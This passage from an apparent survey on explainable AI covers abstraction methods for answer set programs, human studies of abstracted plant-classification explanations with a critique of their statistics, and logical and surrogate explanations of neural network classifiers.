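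In xclingo, programmers can attach a plain-language message to a rule, and the explanation shows that message instead of the technical reference. This makes the output easier to read but no shorter.

### Keeping every solution

The first kind of abstraction is over-approximation, which Saribatur and Eiter (2020), in *Omission-based Abstraction for Answer Set Programs*, apply to the removal of details. Let AS(P) be the answer sets of a program P, and let m be the operation that deletes the removed terms and replaces merged terms with broader ones. A program Q is an abstraction of P if

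m(AS(P)) ⊆ AS(Q)

Every answer set of P therefore has a shortened form that is an answer set of Q. But Q may also have spurious answer sets, which do not correspond to any answer set of P.

To remove a term, the method goes through the rules one by one:

- If a rule does not mention the term, it stays the same.
- If the term is one of the rule's conditions, the method deletes the condition and turns the rule into a choice.
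- If the term is the rule's conclusion, the whole rule goes. So does any constraint that mentions the term.

If the donkey is only five, the original program has one answer set, in which the donkey is a musician. Removing "old" deletes D1 and turns D2 into "the owner may sell a donkey unless it is a musician". The new program has a second, spurious answer set in which the owner sells the young donkey.

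The choice covers both the case where the missing condition held and the case where it did not. It also makes the shortened program a poor basis for explaining a positive conclusion, since "the owner may sell the donkey" does not explain why the owner sold it.

Abstractions with no spurious answer sets can explain solutions too. In *Towards Comprehensible ASP Reasoning by Means of Abstraction*, Saribatur gives the example of stacking blocks on one of several tables. Merging all the other tables into one shows that the same four-step plan works whichever of them a block starts on. However, checking that an abstraction has no spurious answer sets is believed to be harder in general than solving the original program.

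### Finding the cause of a contradiction

If the abstracted program has no answer sets, the original has none either, for the same reason that a plan that fails in a simplified planning model also fails in the full one. The details left in the abstracted program are then enough to explain why the problem has no solution.

Saribatur and Eiter illustrate this with a graph of nine nodes. The task is to colour each node red or green so that connected nodes have different colours. This is impossible because nodes 1, 2 and 3 are all connected to each other. A program that omits the other six nodes still has no solution.

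They call a set of terms C a blocker set of P if removing every term outside C leaves a program with no answer sets. C is minimal if removing any more terms would allow an answer set. Here, the terms for nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a minimal blocker set, since any two of these nodes can have different colours.

To find a blocker set, a program can start with too few details and add more until the contradiction returns. Suppose it starts with only nodes 1 and 2:

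1. The solver finds an answer set in which node 1 is red and node 2 is green.
2. The program checks whether this colouring extends to the whole graph. It does not, because node 3 is connected to both colours.
3. A debugging program looks for omitted terms that could be responsible, for instance because the answer set breaks an original rule that contained them. It puts back the terms for node 3.
4. The solver now finds no answer set, so the loop stops.

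The program then tries to remove each remaining term again, in case the loop restored too much. If the original problem does have a solution, the loop may end at step 2 with an answer set that passes the check.

A simpler method starts with the full program and removes one term at a time as long as the contradiction remains. In tests on unsolvable problems, Saribatur and Eiter found that starting from a small set could produce smaller blocker sets. Either way, the result explains only one contradiction. If the graph had a second triangle elsewhere, someone could delete an edge from the first and still be unable to colour the graph.

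### Unsolvable grid puzzles

Eiter, Saribatur and Schüller (2019), in *Abstraction for Zooming-In to Unsolvability Reasons of Grid-Cell Problems*, applied a similar loop to grid puzzles, but merged cells instead of removing them. Their tool first divides the grid into four large squares. Whenever it finds a spurious solution, it splits one of the squares into four smaller ones. It stops when the contradiction appears, leaving the area that matters in fine detail and the rest coarse.

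In one unsolvable Sudoku, for example, the tool can zoom in on a few regions where the digits 6 and 7 must both go into a column with a single empty cell. This conflict makes the puzzle unsolvable regardless of what the other regions contain.

The researchers tried the tool on 10 unsolvable instances of each type of puzzle. In Reachability, where obstacles cut some cells off from the starting point, it needed 5.4 splits on average, compared with 5.0 for the coarsest suitable division the researchers could find. The tool did less well on Knight's Tour, in which a chess knight has to visit every square once and return to its starting square. It needed between 10.1 and 14.3 splits on average, depending on how it checked for spurious solutions, compared with 5.6 for the coarsest suitable division they could find.

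Ten doctoral students in computer science then marked the area that showed why each of 10 Reachability puzzles and 10 Visitall puzzles was unsolvable. In Visitall, a route has to visit every cell exactly once.

For Reachability, the expected answer was to mark the obstacles around the unreachable cells, and most of the tool's results were similar to the students' answers. But some students marked the unreachable cells themselves. One answer marked a single obstacle whose removal would have made every cell reachable. Eiter and colleagues note that some people also see such a way of fixing the puzzle as an explanation.

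When a Visitall puzzle had two dead ends, most students marked them as the explanation. A route can finish in one dead end but cannot leave it to visit another. The students marked only the dead-end cells, whereas the tool also needed the surrounding obstacles and neighbouring cells to reach a contradiction. In puzzles with narrow passages instead of dead ends, the tool's results were much more detailed than the students' marks. People already know that a route through a one-cell gap cannot return through it, but the tool has to derive this from individual cells.

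Eiter and colleagues conclude that the tool's explanations match human intuition, which seems fair for Reachability but less so for Visitall. The study compared only where people and the tool focused, so it does not show whether the explanations would help anyone understand a puzzle.

### The same answers for any added facts

A positive explanation needs an abstraction that gives the right conclusions without spurious alternatives. Programmers also tend to write general rules once and then add different facts for each case, so the abstraction should work for more than one case. Saribatur and Woltran (2023), in *Foundations for Projecting Away the Irrelevant in ASP Programs*, set out this requirement for removal. The following year, Saribatur, Knorr and colleagues, in *On Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Answer Set Programming*, did so for clustering. In both cases, Q is an exact abstraction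 of P if

m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(Q ∪ m(F)) for every set of facts F

Here P ∪ F is the program P with the facts F added. The left side is the result of solving the full problem and then shortening the answers. The right side is the result of shortening the facts first and then solving the short program. The two must be equal for any facts F.

The 2024 paper's example is a trip to a conference in Hanoi. Under one rule, taking a plane gets you there, and under another, taking a train does. A program can merge these into a single rule about "transportation" and still draw the right conclusions from any facts.

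Such an abstraction often does not exist. For example, there is no exact way to remove "musician" from the donkey program:

1. With no extra facts, the owner sells the 25-year-old donkey in one answer set but not in the other.
2. If someone adds the fact that the donkey is a musician, the owner never sells it.
3. Without the word "musician", the two inputs are identical, so a shorter program has to give the same answers to both.

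In general, inputs that look the same after abstraction must lead to answers that look the same. Saribatur and Woltran show that when terms can be removed exactly, deleting them from the rules is enough. But in some programs, even one with a single rule, nothing can be merged.

The requirement is so strict partly because F can include facts nobody would ever enter. *Beyond Uniform* (Knorr, Saribatur and Gonçalves, 2026) therefore lets the programmer specify which terms can appear as added facts. In the paper's example, a student takes either a knowledge representation course or a software seminar, and anyone who takes the knowledge representation course has also done an AI course. The aim is to merge "knowledge representation course" and "AI course" into "core course".

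This fails if both can be entered as facts. Entering the knowledge representation course rules out the seminar as an alternative, but entering "AI course" does not. If students enter only the specific courses they take, "AI course" is never an input and the conflict disappears. Knorr and colleagues also prove that an abstraction always exists if none of the merged terms can be inputs, although renaming terms in the rules may not be enough to produce it.

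### Irrelevance on the expected inputs

Restricting the permitted terms does not help remove a detail that is a real input but is the same in every case. In *Towards Observing the Effect of Abstraction on Understandability of Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and colleagues describe a researcher who can attend a conference after registering, preparing a talk and getting there. If the talk is ready in every scenario considered, it does not affect who can attend. The paper notes that the exact definition would have to be relaxed to allow its removal.

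Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, relax it by listing the expected inputs. If χ (chi) is this list, an abstraction only has to satisfy

m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F)) for every F in χ

The short program m(P) is now the original with the same deletions and replacements applied to its rules. Details that m removes or merges this way are called χ-irrelevant. The paper also reports an experiment in which people benefited from such abstractions.

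Its main example classifies flowers by whether they have a scent:

- F1: A flower needs water if its habitat is water.
- F2: A flower needs water if its habitat is mud.
- F3: A flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves.

All three expected flowers have spiky leaves, so "spiky" does not help to tell them apart and m removes it. Water and mud both lead to "needs water", so m merges them. The abstracted program has two rules:

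- G1: A flower needs water if its habitat is water or mud.
- G2: A flower has a scent if it needs water and has a head larger than its leaves.

The two programs agree on every expected flower:

| Flower | Leaves, habitat and head | Original conclusions | Abstracted conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Spiky, water, large | Needs water, has a scent | Needs water, has a scent |
| B | Spiky, mud, small | Needs water | Needs water |
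| C | Spiky, sand, large | None | None |

In the original xclingo explanation, flower A has a scent because it has spiky leaves, needs water (its habitat is water) and has a large head. The abstracted explanation omits the spiky leaves and gives the habitat as water or mud.

Over-approximation would have turned F3 into a choice when it removed "spiky", so it would have shown only that flower A may have a scent. Exact abstraction would not have allowed the removal, because it has to account for flowers without spiky leaves.

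### A flower without spiky leaves

Suppose flower D has a water habitat and a large head, but its leaves are not spiky. The original program derives from F1 that D needs water. F3 does not apply, so the program does not derive that D has a scent.

The abstracted program derives from G1 that the flower needs water and from G2 that it has a scent, which is wrong. This error does not violate the definition, because flower D is not in χ. If it were, "spiky" would be relevant and would have to stay.

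The explanation for flower A is therefore faithful only if every flower under consideration has spiky leaves. It omits this detail, which is otherwise decisive because flower A would have no scent without spiky leaves. The detail stops being decisive only when all the flowers share it, as all shuttle launches share the presence of oxygen in the atmosphere. A reader who does not know about this restriction would reasonably expect flower D to have a scent.

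Merging water and mud is safer. The two habitat rules have the same form as those about planes and trains, so the merged rule is correct for any flower, including D. Some mergers are not correct for every input. If no DVD in χ were overdue, the input-relative definition would also allow the library's program to merge books and DVDs, even though their fees differ, and the merged rule could then be wrong about an overdue DVD.

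The range can also be wider than the list. A flower with spiky leaves, a mud habitat and a large head is not among the three, but both programs conclude that it has a scent. They agree on every flower with spiky leaves. A shorter list can make almost any detail irrelevant. If flower A were the only expected input, the definition would allow m to remove the leaves, habitat, need for water and size of the head. The whole program would then be "the flower has a scent", which is correct for flower A but doesn't explain why it has a scent.

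The abstracted program cannot detect that flower D is out of range because, without the word "spiky", flowers A and D have the same description. Any check has to use the original facts before the abstraction deletes them. One note for all the explanations, saying that they apply only to flowers with spiky leaves, would be enough for readers.

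## The plant-classification experiments: testing removal and clustering on people

A shortened answer set program can reach the right conclusion on every expected input and still produce explanations that are no easier to use. Saribatur and colleagues ran a pilot study in 2025 to test whether people find such explanations easier to use, and a second study followed in 2026. Both measured how well participants classified new plants after seeing a few explained examples.

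### Four explanations of one flower

The studies used flowers, mushrooms and cacti, with a separate set of rules for each. Switching to a different kind of plant reduced the risk that people would confuse a new rule with one they had just learned. Each kind of plant had two phases:

1. In the learning phase, participants saw two plants that belonged to the target class, such as flowers with a scent. Each plant came with a picture, a table of its attributes and an explanation of why it belonged to the class.
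2. In the test phase, they saw six new plants without explanations. Three belonged to the class and three did not. Participants classified each plant and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, or chose "I don't know".

Each person therefore classified 18 plants. The groups differed only in the explanations they saw during the learning phase. For flower A, which has spiky leaves, a water habitat and a large head, the four versions would look roughly like this:

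| Group | Why flower A has a scent |
|---|---|
| Default | It has spiky leaves, needs water (its habitat is water) and has a large head |
| Clustering | It has spiky leaves, needs water (its habitat is water or mud) and has a large head |
| Removal | It needs water (its habitat is water) and has a large head |
| Both | It needs water (its habitat is water or mud) and has a large head |

Removal shortened the explanation but not the table of attributes, so people in the removal group could still see that flower A had spiky leaves. They had to infer from the explanation that the leaves did not matter.

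### The 2025 pilot

The pilot involved 71 psychology and computer science students from two universities, who received course credit. They had to decide whether each plant was "dangerous". The paper reports 49 women and 38 men, which adds up to 87, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

Saribatur and colleagues expected abstraction to make people more accurate and more confident. They tested this with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the differences among people within each group. Its result, F, tends to be around 1 if the groups differ only by chance.

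| Effect | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | F = 1.30, p = 0.26 | F = 0.29, p = 0.59 |
| Removal | F = 0.74, p = 0.39 | F = 0.08, p = 0.78 |
| Interaction between the two | F = 0.24, p = 0.63 | F = 0.20, p = 0.66 |

Neither kind of abstraction had a significant effect, but the study could have missed a small or moderate benefit. If about half the students saw clustered explanations, the difference in accuracy would have had to be about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is fairly large, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

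Saribatur and colleagues saw two likely problems with the design. One was the word "dangerous", which some participants mentioned in their comments. Calling a poisonous mushroom harmless is a worse mistake than the reverse, so unsure participants may have chosen "dangerous" to be safe. Their answers would then have depended less on what they had learned from the explanation.

The other problem was that the default explanations may already have been easy to follow. An explanation with only a few conditions leaves little to shorten. The researchers cited earlier experiments on the cognitive window, which suggest that a task has to be moderately complex before an explanation helps. They planned to use a less loaded target word, merge more than two details at a time and add more irrelevant details to remove, but recognised that making the task too hard might make any effect disappear again.

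### The 2026 study

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2025) presented the project as work in progress in *Effect of Abstraction on Understandability of ASP Explanations*, at a workshop in Vienna in November. They published the second study the following year.

Its flower program deals with scent instead of danger. It still merges only two habitats and removes only one attribute, so the explanations are not much more complex than before, at least in this example. The researchers also recorded how long people took to answer. They recruited paid participants through Prolific, whose average age was 36, compared with 23 in the pilot. They used comprehension and attention checks to screen out people who were guessing or tired.

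Of the 157 people who started the survey, 103 finished it. The researchers then excluded three people who had restarted the survey and two who had answered unusually fast.

| Measure | Difference among the four groups | Significant differences between pairs of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | F = 2.72, p = 0.049 | Clustering better than default (p = 0.009); both better than default (p = 0.016) |
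| Answer time | F = 6.41, p = 0.001 | Both faster than default (p = 0.018) and faster than clustering alone (p = 0.017) |
| Confidence | F = 1.58, p = 0.19 | None |

The groups also did not differ in how useful they rated the explanations. The kind of plant did not affect any of the three measures in the table, so the researchers combined the results for flowers, mushrooms and cacti.

They concluded that clustering improves understanding and removal reduces cognitive effort. Eiter and colleagues, including Saribatur, repeat this as a "dual effect" in their survey of explainable answer set programming, without mentioning the study's limits. Both conclusions are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than this summary suggests.

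### A marginal difference in accuracy

The overall p-value for accuracy is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparisons between pairs of groups look more convincing, but their p-values match those of ordinary t-tests with no correction for multiple comparisons. Four groups form six pairs, and a simple correction for all six would require p to be below about 0.008, which neither result achieves. If the researchers had planned only the three comparisons with the default group, the threshold would be about 0.017 and both results would pass.

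The two comparisons also use the same default group, which had only 19 people. If these people happened to be worse than average at the task, both clustering and the combination would look better than they are. The difference between clustering and default is nearly 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect for a small change in wording, and significant results from small groups tend to overestimate the real effect.

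The number of participants is also unclear. The paper gives a final sample of 99, but the exclusions leave 98 of the 103 people who finished. The group sizes add up to 97, as do the numbers of men, women and others. The p-value of 0.049 is so close to the usual 0.05 threshold that one or two people could change whether the result counts as significant.

The groups were also very uneven:

- 19 people saw default explanations
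- 19 saw clustered ones
- 15 saw explanations with details removed
- 44 saw explanations with both kinds of abstraction

The researchers attribute the uneven split to how the survey randomly assigned people while it was running. If each person had an equal and independent chance of joining any group, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in a thousand studies. The assignment may have favoured one group for a harmless technical reason. A more serious possibility is that people in some groups were more likely to give up or fail the checks, because those who remained might then have been unusually capable or patient. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups in age, gender or self-reported knowledge of computer science, which is somewhat reassuring.

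The pilot tested each kind of abstraction across all participants, but the published analysis of this experiment treats the four groups as separate conditions. The pilot's approach would test clustering more directly by comparing the 63 people who saw clustered explanations with the 34 who did not.

Together, the two studies give some reason to think that clustering helps. The second may have succeeded because of its better target word and participant checks, or the difference between the studies may be due to chance. A replication with equal groups and an analysis chosen in advance would help settle this.

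### Clustered explanations contain extra information

Clustering may have improved accuracy without making the explanation easier to understand. The default explanation of flower A includes only water, while the clustered version has "water or mud", which helps anyone who later classifies a flower that grows in mud. People in the default group would not know that mud counts unless their other example grew in mud or they guessed it from "needs water".

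If this were the whole explanation, clustering should have helped more with plants that belonged to the class than with plants that did not, because people who did not know about mud would wrongly reject some scented flowers. The researchers found no significant difference of this kind, although a study of this size could easily miss one. A future study could avoid the problem by showing every group one example from each habitat.

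Overall, participants classified plants that belonged to the class more accurately (82% correct) than those that did not (70%). The researchers note that earlier work found the same pattern for rules that require several conditions at once. The learning phase may also have contributed, because it showed only plants that belonged to the class. Without an explained example of a plant that did not belong, people may have leaned towards answering yes.

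### What the faster answers mean

The researchers measured cognitive effort by answer time, but they recorded it in the test phase, when the explanations were no longer on screen. The times therefore measure how quickly people applied a rule they had already learned, not how quickly they read or understood the explanation.

Someone who has learned the shorter rule can classify a new flower by its habitat and head, without also checking its leaves as the default rule requires. The group with both abstractions was more accurate than the default group as well as faster, so its speed did not come from carelessness.

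To find out whether removal reduces extraneous cognitive load, researchers would also need to record reading time or ask people how much effort the explanations took.

People who saw explanations with both removal and clustering answered faster than people who saw explanations with clustering alone (p = 0.017). The explanations differed only in whether irrelevant details were left out, so this is reasonable evidence that removal saves time once an explanation has been clustered. The paper reports no significant gain in speed from removal alone. With only 15 people in that group, the study could easily have missed a gain, or removal may save time only in combination with clustering. The researchers suggest that the two reinforce each other, but to show this they would need to test the interaction, as they did for accuracy and confidence in the pilot.

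### Every test plant was within range

The researchers decided which attributes were irrelevant by looking at all the plants of each kind, including the ones in the test, so no attribute they removed could affect a correct answer. Every flower had spiky leaves, for example, so nobody lost a point for not knowing that the leaves mattered.

This was a sensible way to test whether a correct abstraction helps people, but it left out the main risk of removal. Someone who saw the explanation without the leaves would probably repeat the abstracted program's mistake about flower D, whose leaves are not spiky, and say that it has a scent, while someone who saw the default explanation would have a good chance of getting it right.

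Removal might therefore save time on familiar plants but cause mistakes on unusual ones. Adding a few plants like flower D to the test would show how often removal causes such mistakes. These mistakes matter in practice because designers rarely know every input their system will receive.

### Confidence, usefulness and missing comparisons

People in the clustering group were more accurate than those in the default group but not significantly more confident. Participants' confidence averaged 80 out of 100 when they were right and 69 when they were wrong, and the researchers conclude that people had a reliable sense of how well they were doing. But the difference is modest, and an average of 69 for wrong answers means that people were often fairly sure of their mistakes.

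The usefulness ratings are even less informative, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with. The researchers take the similar ratings as a sign that all the explanations were useful, but the ratings could equally be similar because none of the explanations helped much. A group that learned from the examples without explanations, like the one in the Island Game experiment, would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

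The study compared longer and shorter symbolic explanations, and no group saw an explanation of a neural network's decision. The study therefore can't show that people understand symbolic systems better than neural ones.

### Merging details without naming them

The researchers suggest that clustering helped by giving the explanation more structure. "Water or mud" groups two values that have the same effect, which may have made the rule clearer to people.

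These explanations listed a group's members, as in "water or mud", instead of naming the group with a word such as "wet". The list needs no definition, which may be why clustering seemed to work better here than invented concepts did in the experiments with alien recipes and family trees.

Lists can also have drawbacks. In *Lions, tigers and bears*, Rissman and Lupyan (2021) asked 174 English speakers to list members of familiar categories. One group saw a label such as "vehicles" and listed six members. The other saw the first three answers from someone in the label group and added three more. The label group's fourth to sixth answers were more typical of the category than the other group's additions, by about a quarter of a point on an eight-point scale. For example, someone who sees "lion, wolf, tiger" may think the category is animals when it is mammals.

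This is less of a problem for the plant explanations, because "water or mud" is a complete list and readers don't have to guess what else belongs. A label could even mislead them, since someone who learned that the flower needs a "wet" habitat might reasonably include snow. But a list of ten habitats would be hard to remember, and a good label would probably be worth the risk. A direct test would give one group the list and another the label.

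### Does removal make an explanation more abstract?

The researchers had not expected removal to leave accuracy unchanged. One possible reason they give is that the default explanations were again too easy for shortening to help. Another is that people may find longer explanations more convincing, as Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues reported in 2020 for machine-learned rules, though a convincing explanation does not necessarily lead to better answers.

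They suggest that removal may not be abstraction in the psychological sense, because it deletes what all the plants have in common and keeps what distinguishes them. They compare this to recognising a Siamese cat by the colour of its eyes rather than by its whiskers or paws, which every cat has. An explanation that mentions only the eyes is shorter, but it leaves out what Siamese cats share with other cats.

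This idea draws on a distinction between two meanings of "abstract". *On abstraction* (Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli, 2020) separates concreteness (how far people can perceive something with their senses) from specificity (how narrow a category is). "Justice" is abstract because it is hard to perceive, while "furniture" is more abstract than "rocking chair" because it is a broader category. The study found only a moderate correlation between the two properties across more than 13,000 English nouns, so a word can be abstract in one sense but not the other.

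Clustering makes an explanation less specific, since "water or mud" is broader than "water". Removal is harder to classify. The rule without spiky leaves is logically more general than the original because it covers more flowers. But a reader who sees only the habitat and head size may take the explanation as a description of what makes scented flowers special, without realising that it leaves out a feature they all share. The researchers think this may have made the rule harder to apply to new plants. They plan to investigate whether removal captures specificity rather than abstraction, and whether it improves accuracy when the default explanation is more complex.

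## Neural networks: extracting logical explanations and making them short

The plant programs consisted of rules, so there was a derivation to shorten. A neural network has no such rules, so a logical explanation of its output has to come from either a proof about its arithmetic or a simpler model that imitates it.

### Writing a network as a formula

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results to a constant. In many networks, it then replaces a negative total with zero. In a classifier, the output neuron with the highest value determines the class. Each of these steps is an equation or a comparison, so a program can write the whole network as one logical formula.

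*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) adds to this formula the conditions that the inputs lie within their permitted ranges and that the network does not choose a certain class. A solver can satisfy the resulting formula because the network assigns some inputs to other classes. But adding the exact values of an input that the network does assign to the class creates a contradiction. The explanation consists of whatever information from those values is needed for the contradiction, much as a blocker set contains the terms that make a problem unsolvable.

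Suppose that three people each vote 0 or 1, and a tiny network outputs the majority. It has one hidden neuron, which computes

h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1)

The output is 1 if h is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The network contains no explicit rule for how many votes are enough. But if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, h is at least 1 however the third person votes, so the output must be 1. A solver can prove this from the arithmetic alone.

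### Sufficient reasons

The first two votes are a sufficient reason for the output. In general, let f(x) be the class that the network gives to an input x. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the class of a particular input v if

f(x) = f(v) for every permitted input x that has the same values as v on all features in S

Researchers also call this an abductive explanation. The set of all features is always sufficient, so they look for a minimal set, which stops being sufficient if it loses any feature.

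Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe the standard search. It relies on a verifier, a program that can prove statements about every input in a given range:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, and ask the verifier whether any values of the free features could change the class.
3. If they could, fix the feature again. If not, leave it free.
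4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature.

If all three people vote 1, the search goes as follows:

1. It frees voter 1. The votes 0, 1, 1 still give 1, so voter 1 stays free.
2. It frees voter 2 as well. The votes 0, 0, 1 give 0, so it fixes voter 2 again.
3. It frees voter 3 as well as voter 1. The votes 0, 1, 0 give 0, so it fixes voter 3 again.

The result is the votes of voters 2 and 3. If the search had started with voter 3, it would have kept the votes of voters 1 and 2. Someone who sees only one of these answers might think that the missing voter had no influence, although all three votes counted equally.

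The example also shows why the search is slow. The program could safely free any one of the voters, but not two at once. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that a program therefore cannot test each feature separately and free all those that pass. The standard search needs one check per feature, and each check can be hard. Even then, a minimal set may not be the smallest. In an example from the paper, fixing the second and third features is minimal, but fixing the first feature alone is also enough.

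### Giving up certainty for a shorter explanation

An explanation can be shorter if it only has to hold most of the time. Suppose we fix voter 1 at 1 and let the others vote either way:

| Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

One vote yields the output in three of the four cases. A set S of features is a probabilistic sufficient reason if the class stays the same with at least a chosen probability δ (delta) when the other features vary at random. One vote is enough when δ = 0.75, but two are necessary when δ = 1.

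The explanation is now half as long, but to be faithful it must also state the probability and how the free features vary. Without the probability, "the output is 1 because voter 1 voted 1" would be wrong in the last row. The figure of three quarters assumes that the other two voters vote independently and are equally likely to choose 0 or 1. If they always voted the same way as each other, it would drop to a half.

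Some popular methods estimate such sets by sampling. Bassan and colleagues tested two of them, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each of three collections. The share of Anchors explanations that were truly sufficient was 25% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 17% on GTSRB (traffic signs) and 3% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). For SIS it was 22%, 6% and 0%. A single exception anywhere in the range is enough to fail the test, so the explanations that failed may still be right in most cases, but they are not guarantees.

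### Hundreds of pixels

Guaranteed explanations of images are large. Boumazouza and colleagues measured how many of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image an explanation has to fix, using the existing tool VeriX+ with and without their own method, FAME. FAME calculates a limit on how far each pixel could push the classification towards another class. It frees a group of pixels only if their combined limits are too small to change the class. VeriX+ then reduces the remaining pixels to a minimal explanation.

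| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 seconds | 224 pixels, 14 seconds |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 seconds | 114 pixels, 34 seconds |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 seconds | 333 pixels, 9 seconds |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 seconds | 322 pixels, 138 seconds |

The paper describes FAME's explanations as consistently smaller, but they were slightly larger for one of the traffic sign networks. The averages cover only images whose class could change within the permitted range; for the others, no pixel needs fixing.

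The free pixels could vary only slightly, by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, which is 5% and 1% of the full range if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The explanation therefore guarantees the result only under slight changes to those pixels. If someone painted over them, the network might no longer classify the image as a 7.

Explanations are easier to produce for tables of data. Labbaf and colleagues trained a small network to predict the risk of a heart attack from 13 measurements. A minimal explanation fixed about eight of them and took 0.08 seconds to compute. A doctor can read eight exact values but learns little from them, because the explanation doesn't cover a patient whose cholesterol is slightly different.

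Boumazouza and colleagues write that a smaller explanation is "strictly better" if it is still sufficient. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but it is an assumption that smaller explanations are also better for readers. People see a set of pixels as a picture, so 160 connected pixels that trace a digit may be clearer than 114 scattered ones.

### Merging neurons to speed up the search

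Bassan and colleagues speed up the search by running it on a smaller network. Their program merges neurons that behave similarly and tracks the error this could cause, so the merged network outputs a range of scores for each class instead of a single score. If the lowest score for the right class is above the highest score for every other class, the explanation is sufficient.

The ranges always contain the original network's scores, so whatever is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original. The reverse does not hold. In the paper's example, a network with three inputs and three hidden neurons chooses class 2, and fixing the third input alone guarantees this. The search proceeds roughly as follows:

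1. The program merges all three hidden neurons. With the third input fixed, class 1 could score between 4 and 28, and class 2 between 17 and 59. The ranges overlap, so the result is unclear.
2. The program looks for an input that changes the class in the merged network and tries it in the original. If the class changed there too, the search would have to fix another input.
3. The class does not change in the original, so the program splits one neuron off again. The ranges are now 8 to 22 and 37 to 55. They no longer overlap, so the third input is enough.

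This is the same approach as the loop for unsolvable grid puzzles. The next table compares the method with the standard search. The explanation sizes are averages, measured when time ran out.

| Images | Time limit | Pixels: merging / standard | Average time to finish: merging / standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 seconds | 204 / 409 | 122 / 208 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 seconds | 308 / 449 | 1,181 / 1,838 seconds |
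| GTSRB | 10,000 seconds | 231 / 502 | 10,235 / 23,504 seconds |

The explanations were much smaller at the time limit, but both searches reach the same explanation if they run to the end, so merging saves computing time without shortening the final result. Merging clusters neurons that the reader never sees, so the explanation is still a list of pixels with no broader terms. Bassan and colleagues suggest that watching the explanation shrink as the network grows could give users more insight, but they did not test this on people.

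### Making logical explanations readable

A sufficient reason fixes each feature separately, so it cannot express that a higher age matters more when cholesterol is also high. Labbaf and colleagues instead derive formulas from the proof of the contradiction, which can relate several features. One formula can cover many patients.

However, the formulas are longer, averaging 51 inequalities for the heart attack network with most methods. One method produced over 67,000 for MNIST. Removing every unnecessary inequality cut one set of heart attack formulas from 51 to about four, but increased the time per patient from 0.04 to 17 seconds. For the larger networks, this step did not finish within the two-hour limit.

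Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) present a faster way to compute explanations in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. A solver normally has to check two cases for each neuron, one where its total is positive and one where the total becomes zero. Their program fixes some neurons to the case that applies to the given input and sets which case the solver tries first for others. Fixing neurons may make the explanation cover fewer inputs, but it remains correct. The method makes deep networks manageable, although the researchers say the explanations are still large and complex.

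Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues, in *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, try to make such formulas readable with geometry. An explanation describes a region of inputs that all receive the same class. For two features at a time, the program looks for the longest straight line within the region. One result for the heart attack network, with both features rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is

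cholesterol = 0.24 − 0.096 × age, for ages from 0.3 to 1

This is far shorter than the original formula, and the guarantee still holds for every point on the line. But hardly any patient will be exactly on the line, so the short version is mainly useful as a hint about the region's shape. When the region is close to round, the line means little, and the program flags such cases.

For digits, the program picks the darkest image in the region, so the pixels that remain bright are ones the guarantee depends on. Formulas that covered small regions gave dense images, while more general formulas, which covered larger regions, gave sparse, fuzzy images that looked less like digits. Leopardi and colleagues consider their results understandable for domain experts such as physicians, but report no test with such experts.

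### A decision tree that imitates the network

The other route is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the network's answers. It is often a decision tree, which asks one question after another until it reaches a class. An algorithm called Trepan builds one in four steps:

1. It replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers.
2. It generates additional examples and asks the network to classify them too.
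3. It chooses the question that best separates the classes. The measure for this is information gain, the amount by which the question reduces uncertainty about the class.
4. It repeats this on each branch until nearly all the examples there have the same class or the tree reaches a size limit.

Nobody has to look inside the network, so the method works for any classifier. Its quality measure is fidelity:

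fidelity = cases where the tree and the network agree ÷ all test cases

The tree can have high fidelity without faithfully describing how the network reached its answer. With a fidelity of 93%, about one loan applicant in 14 would receive an explanation of a decision that the network did not make. Even when the tree and the network agree, the tree may use a different feature that is correlated with the one the network used. The 93% figure also applies only to people who resemble those in the test data.

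A later step can also hide the approximation. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic*, turn a network for breast cancer diagnosis into a tree and the tree into 14 rules. They note that the rules represent the tree exactly but that the tree only approximates the network. Removing three rules raised the rules' accuracy from 89% to 92%, and they eventually reached four rules with the same 92% accuracy. The network's accuracy was 94%. Shortening the rules made them better at diagnosis but not necessarily a better description of the network, because correcting one of the network's mistakes raises accuracy while lowering fidelity.

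### Preferring general concepts

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, expected trees to be easier to understand if their questions used general concepts. They modified Trepan to consult an ontology. When it compares questions, the new version multiplies the information gain of each feature by

log(n) ÷ log(N)

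n is the number of concepts that fall under the feature's concept, and N is the number in the whole ontology. In the paper's small example, the very broad concept "entity" keeps nearly all of its gain, while "loan applicant" keeps 27%. A feature missing from the ontology has zero gain, so the tree never uses it.

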